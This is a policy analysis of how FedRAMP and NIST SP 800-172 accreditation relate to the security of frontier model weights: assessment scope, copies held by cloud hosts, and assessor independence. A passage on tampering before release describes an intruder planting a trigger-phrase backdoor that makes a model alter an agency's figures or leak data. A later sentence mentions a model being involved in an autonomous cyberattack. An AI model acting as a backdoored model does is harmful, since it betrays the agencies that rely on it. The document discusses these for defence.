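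NIST finalized a third revision of SP 800-172 on May 13, 2026. The revision supplements SP 800-53 as well as SP 800-171. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes it as a selection of recommended controls for CUI associated with a "high value asset" or "critical program". According to the alert, the controls are meant to counter attackers who are generally associated with states such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and who can combine cyberattacks with physical access and deception.

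ComplianceForge's *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center* counts 115 requirements in the new revision and describes them as derived from SP 800-53 but exceeding the High baseline. The company sells compliance documents, so it has a reason to emphasize how much is new. But its description fits NIST's approach, since the catalogue includes controls stronger than those in any baseline.

SP 800-172 protects government information, and a federal agency decides which of its requirements a contractor must meet. A developer's own weights would normally fall outside it. A developer could still apply the requirements to its weight storage voluntarily, and an outside assessor could check the result using the procedures in *SP 800-172A Rev. 3* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). If the assessment covered the systems that hold the weights, it would be better evidence of resistance to attacks by states than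 a Class D certification.

### What a High baseline could still stop

A well-implemented High baseline would still defeat many attempts to steal weights. Most attackers don't have a state's resources. They send phishing messages, try passwords from earlier breaches, scan for unpatched machines and look for storage left open to the internet. The Class D list includes measures against each of these: phishing-resistant login, vulnerability scans, prompt repair of flaws, standard configurations and network rules that block traffic by default.

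The controls also reinforce one another. An intruder who gets past the login may have an account that can't reach the weights. If the account can reach them, the intruder still has to get a terabyte past the network controls without setting off an alarm. FedRAMP requires penetration tests for every class and red team exercises for Classes C and D, so skilled testers should have tried to break into the service before a real attacker does.

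On RAND's scale, these controls would probably stop most of the opportunistic professionals at SL2 and some of the criminal groups and insiders at SL3. This estimate is based on how the attacks and controls work, not on a measured rate of thefts prevented. It also depends heavily on the controls being implemented well. A provider could meet many of them on paper and still leave its weights exposed if it gave hundreds of people access to the weights and set its alarms only for customer data.

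The baseline may also slow down a state attacker. An intelligence service that can't use a phished password has to find a software flaw, recruit an employee or tamper with equipment. Each of these takes more effort and gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. NIST advises adding controls for APTs on top of the baseline.

For an outsider, the useful information is mostly in the values and additions that the provider chose, which the class letter doesn't reveal. A customer or researcher who can question the developer would learn more from asking:

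- how many accounts can read the weights, and whether any of them can do so without a second person's approval;
- whether the encryption and monitoring cover the weights or only customer data;
- how fast data can leave the weight storage, and whether hardware enforces the limit;
- how often the developer tests for exfiltration, and whether the test uses a file as large as the model.

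## Which copies of the weights fall inside the assessed system

Federal controls apply only to the systems a provider submits for assessment, so a certification could cover all of a developer's copies of its weights or only a few.

### The Minimum Assessment Scope

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to identify all information resources likely to handle federal customer data or to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the federal customer data in the service. FedRAMP calls these resources together the cloud service offering. The certification doesn't cover anything else the company owns.

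Most of the terms in the rule are broad. FedRAMP counts employees, policies and code as information resources, as well as machines. A resource handles data if it does anything with it, including displaying or deleting it. But FedRAMP defines "likely" only as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", so two competent people could disagree about how the rule applies to the same system.

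Federal customer data covers only what agencies put into a service. That would include the weights of a model an agency trained itself and uploaded to a cloud service, but not a developer's own weights. A machine that holds the developer's weights is still in scope if it also handles agency data.

It is less clear whether the assessed system includes weights that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on a customer's material. If an agency supplies its case files for fine-tuning, the new weights may be able to reproduce passages from them, so a machine that stores those weights probably handles federal customer data even if the weights themselves don't count as such. In a January 2025 draft of its boundary policy, FedRAMP barred providers from reusing federal information for shared purposes without the agency's consent, and applied this to machine learning models trained on that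 information. The current scope rule has no such provision.

### Six places where a developer keeps weights

FedRAMP doesn't mention model weights in its rule, so the results below come from applying the rule's general test to a developer with a separate government service. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training.

| Place | Does it handle agency data? | Could tampering there affect agency data? | Result |
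|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | No, unless the developer trains on agency data | Yes, if the altered weights pass testing | Arguable |
| Checkpoint store | No, unless it holds models fine-tuned on agency data | Yes, if the government service loads an altered file | Arguable |
| Researchers' machines | No | Only if they can change a release or the service | Out |
| Evaluation systems | No, unless the tests use agency data | Possibly, if false results let a bad model through | Out |
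| Commercial serving fleet | No | No | Out |
| Government serving environment | Yes | Yes | In |

Only the government serving environment is clearly inside the assessed system, because its machines must hold the weights and the agency's text in memory at the same time. The storage they load the weights from is almost certainly inside too, since anyone who replaced the file would change how the service handles agency documents.

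The commercial fleet is outside the assessed system only because this developer keeps it separate. Federal employees may still use it. FedRAMP's scope guidance gives public AI chatbots as an example of a service outside the program, provided that staff enter only public or non-sensitive information. A coding assistant is also out of scope when it works on public code, but not when it works on code the agency has to protect. An agency's use of a commercial AI service is therefore not evidence that anyone has assessed the service for FedRAMP.

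Whether a researcher's machine is in scope depends on what the researcher does. The January 2025 draft mentions laptops belonging to engineers who manage a cloud service, and says the provider may have to explain how it wipes them before disposal. A researcher's workstation could hold a full copy of the weights and still be out of scope if it had no access to the service, even though it may well be an easier target for a thief than the service itself.

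Evaluation systems test what a model can do and how it behaves. They fall outside the assessed system if the developer writes its own test questions, but inside it if the developer tests new models on real conversations from agency users. An evaluation system arguably also belongs inside if its results decide whether a model reaches the government service, since an intruder could falsify them to get a tampered model approved.

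RAND's list of environments also included on-premises deployment, in which another organization runs the model. FedRAMP's scope rule excludes software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's systems, unless the provider and agency share responsibility for operating it. A copy of the weights that an agency runs entirely by itself would presumably be excluded. The agency would still have to authorize its own system, but FedRAMP wouldn't have assessed the machines that hold the weights.

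### Tampering before release

If a checkpoint store holds no agency data, the risk of theft gives little reason to include it in the assessed system, but the risk of tampering gives a better one. Suppose an intruder can write to the store and trains the model to behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase. The developer doesn't notice and copies the altered model into the government environment. Later, an agency employee asks the assistant to edit a budget that contains the phrase, and the model changes some of the figures or puts confidential text into a web request that the intruder can read. The intruder has compromised the integrity or confidentiality of the agency's data without breaking into the government environment.

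Whether the store is "likely" to affect agency data depends on whether the provider assumes that someone has already compromised it. If so, the store and the training cluster both seem to belong clearly inside the assessed system. If the provider also counts the chance that someone attempts such an attack, gets past testing and reaches an agency's files, it could reasonably consider the combined chance small and leave both systems out.

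The January 2025 draft favored the broader approach, since it called for assessing systems "whose compromise would pose a risk" to federal information. The current rule doesn't settle the matter, and assessors don't seem to either. Schellman's *The FedRAMP Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes the scope as including resources that "could affect" federal customer data. Almost any system that contributes to a model could affect that data, so this reading would include far more than the word "likely" does.

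Other wording changes have mixed effects on which systems are covered. The January draft covered only systems that "directly" affect federal information and listed development environments among those a provider might leave out. FedRAMP (2025) replaced "directly" with "likely" in its April draft, so a developer can no longer exclude a training cluster merely because its effect on agency data is indirect. A training cluster is a kind of development environment, but the comparison with ordinary software is inexact because engineers can't check a trillion weights by reading them, as they can with new code before release.

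The rule also protects agency data, which doesn't clearly include a model's answers. Until October 2025, FedRAMP referred to "federal information", which covers information created for the government and so would include an answer written for an agency. The version history in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) describes the switch to "federal customer data" as part of an update with "no substantive changes", but the difference could matter for AI services. Federal customer data is what the agency supplies, so a false answer may not count as damage to it unless the agency stores the answer in the service. The argument for including the weights is therefore much stronger for an assistant that edits uploaded files than for one that only answers questions.

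A developer can also reduce the risk of tampering enough to justify leaving the checkpoint store out of the assessed system. For example, it could digitally sign the final weights after testing and have the government service reject any file that doesn't match the signature, including one that an intruder altered in storage. The signature wouldn't help against tampering during training, because the developer would then be signing a model that was already altered.

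This would be a sensible protection for agencies, but it does nothing against theft, because a thief only needs to read the file, which leaves the signature on the original valid. A developer concerned about integrity could therefore secure the store against changes, exclude it from the assessment and leave hundreds of people able to copy the weights.

If the developer includes the store, it will probably have to restrict who can read the weights as well as who can change them, because the controls on logins and access cover both. The store may still be less protected than the serving machines. FedRAMP lets security categories vary between resources according to the information they handle or affect, so the developer could presumably justify a lower category for a store that holds no agency documents. FedRAMP's rules for 20x certification at Class B also recommend, but don't require, that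 a provider apply every Key Security Indicator to everything in scope.

### Who draws the scope and who can object

The provider decides what is in scope, keeps the scope current as the service changes and documents it in the certification package. FedRAMP wants the scope narrow enough to avoid "unnecessary review" of components that don't affect the service's security. Schellman, which sells FedRAMP assessments, tells its clients that they have authority over scoping under the new rules. Schellman also says FedRAMP never finished its earlier boundary guidance because the parties couldn't agree on how much protection different types of data needed.

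The provider's decision is open to challenge, though. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), providers at Classes B, C and D must be assessed against all applicable FedRAMP rules, including the scope rule, at least once a year. Assessors must examine the systems directly and not rely on documents or screenshots. They must also report any failures or disputes in a summary, which the provider must include in its package without changing the meaning.

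Agencies can also look for gaps. FedRAMP's *Certification Package Overview* (2026) requires the overview to include the resources in scope, the information flows between them and the third-party services they use. An agency that reads the overview carefully might notice that the government service loads its weights from a store that the developer left out.

An assessor could reasonably object if the developer had excluded a logging server that receives agency prompts. It could also argue for including the checkpoint store if an altered file could pass into the service unchecked. But it couldn't insist on including a research cluster merely because a theft there would be disastrous for the developer. If the assessor and developer disagree about what "likely" means, the assessor can record the dispute. FedRAMP, which describes itself as the final assessor, can then decide whether to certify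 the service, and each agency can decide whether to use it.

A provider may also describe systems outside the scope in a supplement to its package, as long as it clearly marks them as uncertified. To reassure agencies, a developer could use the supplement to explain how it protects the weights on its research cluster. No rule requires this, and an assessor wouldn't necessarily have tested the claims.

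### The older authorization boundary

Agencies used to have more influence over the scope. FedRAMP's 2018 guidance on the authorization boundary let providers leave out development environments that contained no federal information. The provider had to disclose any connection between such an environment and the service, and the agency's authorizing official could ask the provider to include the environment, depending on what federal information passed over the connection.

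FedRAMP (2021) went further in a revised draft. The authorizing official would decide what belonged inside the boundary, in consultation with the provider. A development or test environment would have to be included if it used federal data or if federal employees had access to it for any reason, even training. The provider would also have to draw a diagram of the system with a red border around everything in scope, and show the development environment and the location of backups even if they were outside the border.

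FedRAMP proposed abandoning the authorization boundary in April 2025 because the term caused confusion. An agency draws its own authorization boundary around the system it operates, and that boundary always includes more than the provider's product. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), published with the May preview of the new rules, describes the change as reducing reliance on a single traditional diagram. Schellman notes that the final rules don't explicitly require such a diagram.

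For a developer's weights, losing the diagram may matter more than losing the official's power to bring a development environment into scope. The older guidance based that power on the environment's federal information, which a training cluster normally doesn't contain. But an agency could at least have used a diagram of the development environment and the backups to learn where to ask about other copies of the model. The current rules require a description of information flows within the service, which may reveal less about systems outside it.

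Both approaches are still in use. The new rule has applied to initial 20x certifications since July 4, 2026, but an existing provider can wait to adopt it until its first independent assessment that starts after January 1, 2027. Until then, readers of an AI developer's package need to check which definition of scope it uses.

### One well-guarded copy among several

The value of protecting one copy depends on how exposed the others are. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at four sites, with these chances of a successful theft over some period:

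- government serving environment, 0.5%;
- commercial serving fleet, 2%;
- checkpoint store, 3%;
- researchers' machines, 5%.

These numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real company. If the thefts are independent of one another, the chance that no copy is stolen is the product of the chances that each site stays safe:

0.995 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.899

The chance of losing at least one copy is 1 minus this product, or about 10.1%. If the work required for accreditation cut the risk in the government environment from 0.5% to 0.1%, the total risk would only fall to about 9.8%. If nobody could break into that environment, the total would still be 9.7%. Halving the risk on the researchers' machines would reduce the total far more, to 7.8%.

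The result depends partly on the assumption that the government environment started as the safest site. If it had the 5% risk and the researchers' machines had the 0.5%, the same fivefold reduction would cut the total from 10.1% to 6.4%. The government environment might be riskier than the researchers' machines if a developer builds its government service in a hurry, with new staff and unfamiliar tools.

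The thefts probably wouldn't be independent either, because one stolen administrator account might give access to several sites. The total risk would be 5% if thefts at the safer sites happened only together with a theft at the weakest one, and 10.5%, the sum of the four risks, if no two thefts ever happened together. Anywhere in this range, cutting the government environment's risk from 0.5% to 0.1% lowers the total by at most 0.4 percentage points.

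An intruder who finds the government environment too difficult to breach may try the researchers' machines instead, which would raise the risk there and cancel some of the gain.

### When sites share systems

So far, the accreditation has improved security only in the government environment. The effect could be much larger if the developer's sites share machines, staff or software.

In the simplest case, a developer serves government and commercial customers from the same environment. The shared machines handle federal customer data, so the commercial copies of the weights on them are also in scope. The developer in the example would then have three sites instead of four. If the shared environment has a 2% risk, the total risk is 9.7%. Cutting that 2% to 0.4%, the same fivefold reduction as before, lowers the total to 8.2%.

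Developers with separate environments may still use the same systems to control them. The January 2025 draft placed authentication systems, management tools, privileged security tools, and keys and other secrets inside the boundary. The current rule doesn't list them, but its test leads to much the same result. If a company uses one login system for everything, an intruder who controls that system could get into the government service, so the login system is likely to affect agency data. Phishing-resistant login and monitoring for unusual account activity might then protect researchers' accounts too.

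Build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble software and install it on servers, are similar. A pipeline that delivers models to both government and commercial machines could introduce a tampered file into either, so the developer would have good reason to include the pipeline in the assessed system. Tighter control over who can use it would protect the weights it delivers to every customer.

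Employees also count as information resources. In a small company, the engineers who run the government service may also run the commercial servers and maintain the checkpoint store. The screening and training that federal controls require would then apply to people with access to most copies of the weights.

A modest improvement across all sites can reduce overall risk more than a large improvement at one site. In the original example, suppose accreditation cuts the risk in the government environment to 0.1% and also lowers the risk at the other three sites by a fifth, because they share systems with it.

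| Assumed effect of accreditation | Total risk before | Total risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the separate government environment improves, from 0.5% to 0.1% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Government environment improves to 0.1%, and the other three risks fall by a fifth | 10.1% | 7.9% |
| One environment serves all customers and improves from 2% to 0.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% |

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much improvement to expect from shared systems. A shared login system can have stricter settings for government accounts than for researchers. Assessing the login system also doesn't bring every system that relies on it into scope. The research cluster could use the same logins as the government service and still have unencrypted storage, no limits on outgoing data and far too many authorized users, none of which an assessor would have to examine.

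Developers also have a reason to keep the sites apart, because every system in scope adds to the cost of certification. FedRAMP argues for a narrow scope because assessing systems with little effect on federal information leaves less effort for the systems that matter more, and may make them less secure. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect agency data. A separate government environment, with its own staff, logins and build pipeline, could protect agencies better than a shared one. But the more completely a developer separates it, the less an outsider can infer from the government environment's certification about copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

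## AI products sold to government through already accredited clouds

An AI developer can sell to federal agencies without holding any accreditation itself. It can give its model to an accredited cloud company, or run its own application on that company's platform, and rely on safeguards the company already operates. This is usually called inheritance. As of November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI held its own FedRAMP High accreditation, although agencies could use models from both companies in FedRAMP High environments.

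### How inheritance works

The process starts with the host's accreditation. Google Cloud says it holds a FedRAMP High authorization that covers more than 150 services. A developer that rents Google's machines doesn't have to prove that the data center has guards and locks, because it can rely on Google's assessment.

The host then has to explain where its responsibility ends. Google does this in a Customer Responsibility Matrix, which describes the customer's part in meeting the controls of the High baseline. The host handles some controls alone, while others are split or fall entirely to the customer. For a developer that runs its own AI application on a rented platform, the division might look like this:

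| Safeguard | Host | AI developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Guards the data center | Relies on the host | Relies on the host |
| Encryption at rest | Supplies encryption and key storage | Chooses what to encrypt and who can use the keys | Chooses what to upload |
| Least privilege | Limits its own staff's access | Limits its engineers' access | Decides which employees get accounts |
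| Blocking network traffic by default | Protects the shared network | Sets the rules for its own machines | Protects its own network |
| Staff screening | Screens its own staff | Screens its own staff | Screens its own staff |

An independent assessor tests the developer's part and should also check that the developer uses the inherited safeguards correctly. The assessor normally accepts the host's test results for those safeguards instead of repeating the tests. The agency tests its own settings, as it would for any certified service.

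Model weights can be exposed even when the cloud host secures its own systems well. Google lets customers control the keys that encrypt their stored data and promises that its staff can't see the unencrypted keys. This should make it hard for a Google employee to read weights that a developer keeps in storage, but it wouldn't help if the developer let hundreds of its own engineers use the keys.

The host's grade doesn't automatically pass to the product either. Google Cloud tells customers with High requirements to select a particular set of restrictions and warns that some of the necessary settings "aren't enforced by default". A developer can also build a Moderate product on a High host, which requires proving fewer controls than a High product would. So a developer could truthfully advertise a product as built on a FedRAMP High cloud even if it had a lower grade or none.

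FedRAMP doesn't certify AI models. Google Cloud explains that individual language models have no authorization of their own and no record in FedRAMP's Marketplace, the public list of certified services. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude for government*, this is because AI models are "software components, not cloud services". The claim that Claude is FedRAMP High therefore means that some of the cloud services that run Claude are authorized at that level.

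### Who holds each accreditation

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models through Bedrock, which is also available in GovCloud, its separate regions for government work. AWS announced approval for two Claude models in *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) and added models from OpenAI in *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Google's counterpart to Bedrock is Vertex AI.

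OpenAI also publishes a compliance table for its government products. The news site FedScoop has reported on Google in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026) and on xAI in *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. IL4 and IL5 are Defense Department grades for sensitive unclassified work.

| Product | Holder of the accreditation | Class or level | Host | Date and source |
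|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock (GovCloud) | AWS | High (Class D), IL4/5 | AWS | First models May 2025, AWS; current in November 2026, Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Vertex AI | Google | High (Class D) | Google Cloud | November 2026, Anthropic |
| Claude for Government | Palantir | High (Class D) | Palantir FedStart | November 2026, Anthropic |
| Claude Enterprise | None | Moderate (Class C) in process through 20x | Anthropic's commercial infrastructure | November 2026, Anthropic |
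| Anthropic's own Claude API | None | Not authorized | Anthropic | November 2026, Anthropic |
| ChatGPT and API for FedRAMP | OpenAI | 20x pilot, Moderate (Class C) | OpenAI; underlying cloud not listed | Certified status dated January 9, 2026, FedRAMP |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock (GovCloud) | AWS | High (Class D), IL4/5 | AWS | June 25, 2026, AWS |
| ChatGPT Gov on Azure OpenAI | Presumably Microsoft, for the model service | No level listed | Microsoft Azure, with the agency hosting the application | November 2026, OpenAI |
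| Gemini for Government | Google | 20x pilot, Class B | Google | November 3, 2026, FedScoop |
| Grok Enterprise for Government | None yet; xAI is applying | High (Class D) sought | Not reported | April 2026, FedScoop |

Accreditation applies to the service, so one developer's models can be available at several grades. An agency can use OpenAI's models at Moderate from OpenAI or at High from AWS. Google's assistant for government has a pilot Class B certification, while Google Cloud offers Gemini models to software developers in a FedRAMP High environment. The grade therefore does not appear to measure how well a company protects its weights. If it did, Google would seem to protect one family of models at two different levels.

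OpenAI's FedRAMP Moderate certification is a lower grade than that of models on Bedrock, but it is probably better evidence of OpenAI's own security. OpenAI is the provider of the FedRAMP versions of ChatGPT and the API, so the assessment must have covered some of its staff, machines and procedures, whereas AWS had to pass the assessment for Bedrock. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, OpenAI runs these versions with additional access restrictions and requires API customers to use a separate government address.

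FedRAMP authorization is still limited evidence that OpenAI protects its model weights. The FedRAMP version of the API offers the same flagship GPT models as the commercial API, so OpenAI presumably serves the same weights to ordinary customers under less restrictive conditions. New models also reach the FedRAMP product quickly. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, that GPT-5.6 had become available through it weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack.

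### Claude for Government and Palantir

Anthropic confirms that Claude for Government runs on FedStart, a platform from the software company Palantir. FedStart lets other companies run their products inside Palantir's accredited environments. AWS's marketplace listing *Palantir FedStart* describes it as a way to avoid "an onerous and expensive accreditation process".

According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026), Claude for Government holds its authorization through Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services, and Schellman was the independent assessor. Anyone looking for it in FedRAMP's Marketplace has to search under the Palantir name. FedRAMP's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service* entry is easy to mistake for the right one, but it is a separate record, and its 18 agency authorizations are not approvals of Claude.

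At launch, Google Cloud announced that Claude would be available through FedStart on Google's cloud, so Google would supply the machines, Palantir would operate the accredited platform and Anthropic would supply the application. Anthropic's current description mentions only Palantir, so the cloud provider may have changed since.

It isn't clear which company's machines hold the weights for Claude for Government. Anthropic describes "a dedicated government environment" inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary, and says that sign-in and inference (running the model) for Claude Code, its coding tool, go through that boundary. The weights could be stored on machines there, or the application could pass each request to an accredited model service run by Google or Amazon. In the second case, Palantir would have no copy of the weights to protect.

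This arrangement probably provides more evidence about Anthropic's security than Bedrock does. Anthropic supplies the whole application, and the assessment should cover any of its engineers who can change it inside the accredited environment. But Anthropic keeps that environment separate from its commercial service, so the same engineers might work under looser rules elsewhere.

When Palantir announced Anthropic's use of FedStart in April 2025, it promised Claude at both FedRAMP High and IL5, but Anthropic now lists IL5 as not included for Claude for Government.

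### The copy of Claude on Amazon Bedrock

AWS itself runs the models on Bedrock. Its user guide page *Data protection* describes a "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider in every region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. When a provider delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software in the accounts. The page doesn't mention weights, but the copy must include them, because AWS couldn't run the model otherwise.

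For Claude, the parties would have the following access:

- Anthropic has the original weights but can't enter the deployment accounts, so it can't see customers' prompts or Claude's answers there.
- AWS has a copy of the weights on its own systems and controls who can reach it.
- The agency sends prompts and receives answers, and has no reason to handle the weights.

The rule against access by model providers protects customers from Anthropic. It also gives the weights some protection, since an intruder who took over an Anthropic engineer's account couldn't use it to enter the Bedrock accounts. But such an intruder would have little need to enter them, because Anthropic has its own copies of the weights.

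It is harder to tell whether AWS employees can read the weights. AWS advertises "zero operator access" for the system that runs OpenAI's models on Bedrock. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a guide page for AWS's European sovereign cloud, describes zero operator access as a data security model for Bedrock and lists exceptions. For two recent Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS by default keeps all traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and its staff may review what the automated filters flag. The policy and its exceptions concern what customers send and receive.

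Zero operator access may protect the weights indirectly. If no AWS employee can log in to a machine that is answering a prompt, or read its memory, the weights there should be as hard to reach as the prompt. But AWS also has to receive the weights from the developer, store them and copy them to each region, and those steps don't involve customer prompts. AWS could keep its promise about customer data while some of its engineers had access to the stored weights.

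Anthropic also needs an approved way to send complete models to another company for this delivery, and any cap on outgoing data has to make an exception for it. The assessment of Bedrock should cover AWS's end of the transfer. It would be harder to argue that the assessment covers the Anthropic machine that sends the files, unless the possibility of tampering brings that machine into scope.

Adding a copy in an accredited cloud can't by itself make the developer's other copies safer. In the earlier example, the developer's commercial servers, checkpoint store and researchers' machines had a total risk of 9.7% without any government environment. An extra copy on Bedrock with a risk of 0.1% would raise the total to 9.8%. The total would fall only if the host's copy replaced a less secure one. If the developer closed its commercial servers, which had a 2% risk, and moved all those customers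 to a host with a 0.5% risk, the total would fall from 9.7% to 8.3%.

The accreditation is decent evidence that the GovCloud copies of the weights are protected, since an assessor has tested AWS against the High baseline and the weights have to be on the machines that handle agency data. It is weaker evidence for copies in other AWS regions, even though the same Bedrock team operates them. Anthropic lists Bedrock in the ordinary US regions at FedRAMP Moderate. The accreditation provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's own research systems, because AWS's logins, staff screening and network rules don't apply there.

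A customer can accept a cloud host's service and still object to the AI developer, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic. Bedrock had approval to run Claude at IL4 and IL5 when the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. The dispute was over Anthropic's restrictions on how the military could use its models, not stolen weights, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A federal court in California ruled one designation unlawful in August, but the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate one in September.

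### Approval of models that anyone can download

FedRAMP certifies only services, but AWS also approves models one at a time for use in GovCloud. It is probably deciding which models to bring within its accredited service. In a June newsletter, AWS (2026) named OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two sizes of GPT-OSS and several Nvidia models among the newly approved models. It described Claude Opus 4.8 only as "now available" in GovCloud. An agency that needs an approved model has to check the list of approved models, because a model can be available in GovCloud without being on it.

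OpenAI lets anyone download the weights of GPT-OSS, and Meta also released the weights of Llama 3, which was among the models approved in 2025. Both models received the same FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval as GPT-5.4 and Claude, whose weights are secret. The approval therefore can't depend on whether a model's weights are confidential.

AWS has strong business reasons to protect secret weights, since after a leak it could lose the trust of every developer that supplies Bedrock. But those reasons, and whatever AWS has promised developers in its contracts, are separate from the federal approval.

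### xAI's application

xAI is trying to get a High accreditation in its own name. FedScoop reported in April 2026 that the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring the company's application for Grok Enterprise for Government. The service will have to meet more than 400 controls and pass an independent assessment and document reviews. FedScoop cited an estimate from Schellman that the process could last a couple of years.

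That timetable could be a problem because xAI has to apply under Rev5, which closes to new applications in June 2027. If it isn't ready by then, it will need the 20x version of Class D, which is still only a planned pilot.

If xAI succeeds, the result would be better evidence about the developer than a High grade inherited through Bedrock, because xAI would have to document and defend its own access rules, monitoring and staff screening for the service. It might still inherit physical security and other controls from a cloud company, and its training clusters could remain outside the scope.

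Much of the public debate about the application has concerned Grok's output, which FedRAMP doesn't assess. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that authorization would "undermine public trust" in how the government adopts AI, and pointed to biased answers from Grok. More than 30 civic groups had already asked the government to bar Grok over racist, false and sexually exploitative output. These may be good reasons for an agency to avoid Grok, but a service could produce such output and still meet the security controls. Wirtschafter's concern makes sense if the public would take the accreditation as a general endorsement of the company.

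Agencies also began using Grok without waiting for accreditation. In September 2025, the General Services Administration agreed to offer it for $0.42 per agency for 18 months, with an "upgrade path" to subscriptions "aligned" with FedRAMP and the defense levels, according to GSA (2025). That wording doesn't establish that anyone has certified the service. By April 2026, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services were among the agencies using Grok to varying degrees.

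### What developers claim for their accreditations

Developers mostly present accreditation as permission to handle government work. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) calls FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 "the highest levels of cloud security certification" for unclassified information and describes the document analysis and AI agents that agencies can now use. OpenAI (2026) emphasizes similar uses in its announcement of the Moderate authorization and tells agencies where to find the assessment scope and supporting evidence. Neither company claims in these announcements that its model weights are safe from theft.

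The announcements are less precise about which products are covered. OpenAI announced authorization for "ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform", the names of its ordinary commercial products. Its later compliance matrix, *Product compliance status* (2026), lists FedRAMP only for the two special government versions, and commercial audits such as SOC 2 for the ordinary products. Anthropic announced in 2025 that "Claude models" were approved, although the approval covered only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic mentioned newer models, including Claude 4, as possible additions.

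Sales material can blur the distinction further. One purchase guide from Carahsoft, which resells software to government, advertises AI with FedRAMP High authorization and names both Claude for Government and the commercial Claude for Enterprise in the same sentence. A hurried buyer could easily conclude that both products are authorized. Anthropic is clear that Claude Enterprise isn't authorized, even when bought through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online software store. AWS may add to the confusion by using the word "inherit" in its marketing to describe the security of Marketplace products.

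Anthropic has also become more careful in how it describes its compliance. Its *Public Sector FAQs* (2026), from March, cited a private attestation as showing that Claude Enterprise "meets compliance requirements" for controlled unclassified information. By November, the company had added that the attestation isn't a government authorization and that customers have to judge for themselves whether it is enough.

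The number of government customers doesn't show how many use an accredited product. Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude. The discount it announces covers Claude for Government, Claude Enterprise and the Claude API, and Anthropic recommends Enterprise for government work that doesn't require FedRAMP.

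In these announcements and product pages, the developers don't offer their accreditations as evidence of weight security, so readers who treat them that way are making their own inference. It would be different if a developer cited FedRAMP in its frontier safety framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models, because such a policy is supposed to cover protection against theft. A reader would then need to check whose accreditation it is. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, but a developer couldn't reasonably show that its own weight storage complies by pointing to a copy of its model on Bedrock, because the compliance there is AWS's.

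## Who assesses the provider, and how independent they are

AWS and OpenAI had to put their government services through an outside assessment. The assessor is normally a private firm that the company under assessment chooses and pays. Anyone who relies on the resulting certification is relying on that firm's skill and its willingness to report problems it finds at a client.

### From hiring to report

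The developer picks a firm from the recognized assessors listed in FedRAMP's Marketplace. Some of these firms also sell advice. A firm could advise one customer and assess another, and would be called a "third-party assessment organization" (3PAO) in both roles, which is one reason FedRAMP dropped the name. FedRAMP can also assess a service itself, but it limits this to services it has prioritized and describes it as "extremely rare".

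The developer then supplies evidence and explains how its safeguards work. According to FedRAMP's guidance, *Performing FedRAMP Assessments*, the assessor should watch live processes and talk to the developer's engineers about their design choices and how the system might fail. The assessor should also do its own research to test what the engineers say.

The assessor then writes a short summary of its findings for each control or Key Security Indicator. The developer adds these to the certification package, along with the overall summary that records any failures and disputes.

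The assessor's influence over the decision depends on the path. On the agency path, the assessor usually oversees the assessment on the agency's behalf and recommends whether to authorize the service. The agency can also ask for extra tests or a traditional assessment report. On the program path, according to FedRAMP's summary of the 2026 changes, assessors no longer make an overall recommendation or write a separate report. They join the developer in FedRAMP's review and explain their findings and concerns. A developer on this path therefore can't press the assessor for a favorable overall recommendation, but it can still press for favorable findings on individual controls.

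FedRAMP also tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements that aren't written on its website. This protects providers from assessors' personal preferences, but it also limits what an assessor can do about model weights. For example, an assessor could suggest that the developer require a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights, but it couldn't mark the developer down for not doing so, because FedRAMP doesn't require dual authorization in any class.

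### Verification and validation

The 2026 rules divide the assessor's work into verifying that the developer built its safeguards as documented and validating that they work.

Suppose a developer's documents describe a firewall that stops the weight storage from sending data to unapproved addresses. For verification, the assessor would check the firewall's settings. For validation, the assessor would check records of blocked and permitted traffic, or try to send data from the storage to an unapproved address. The firewall could pass verification but fail validation if the storage had another connection that bypassed it.

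Validation is probably the more valuable check for weight security, because a safeguard has to work to stop a thief, whatever the developer intended. But the assessor only has to validate safeguards against FedRAMP's requirements, so it doesn't have to test the exfiltration controls on a model file.

Developers can also use representative samples, as long as they document and explain them. Suppose 200 machines can read the weights and two of them have faulty settings that would let an intruder in. If the assessor examines 20 machines at random, the chance that it misses both faulty ones is:

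(180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 0.81

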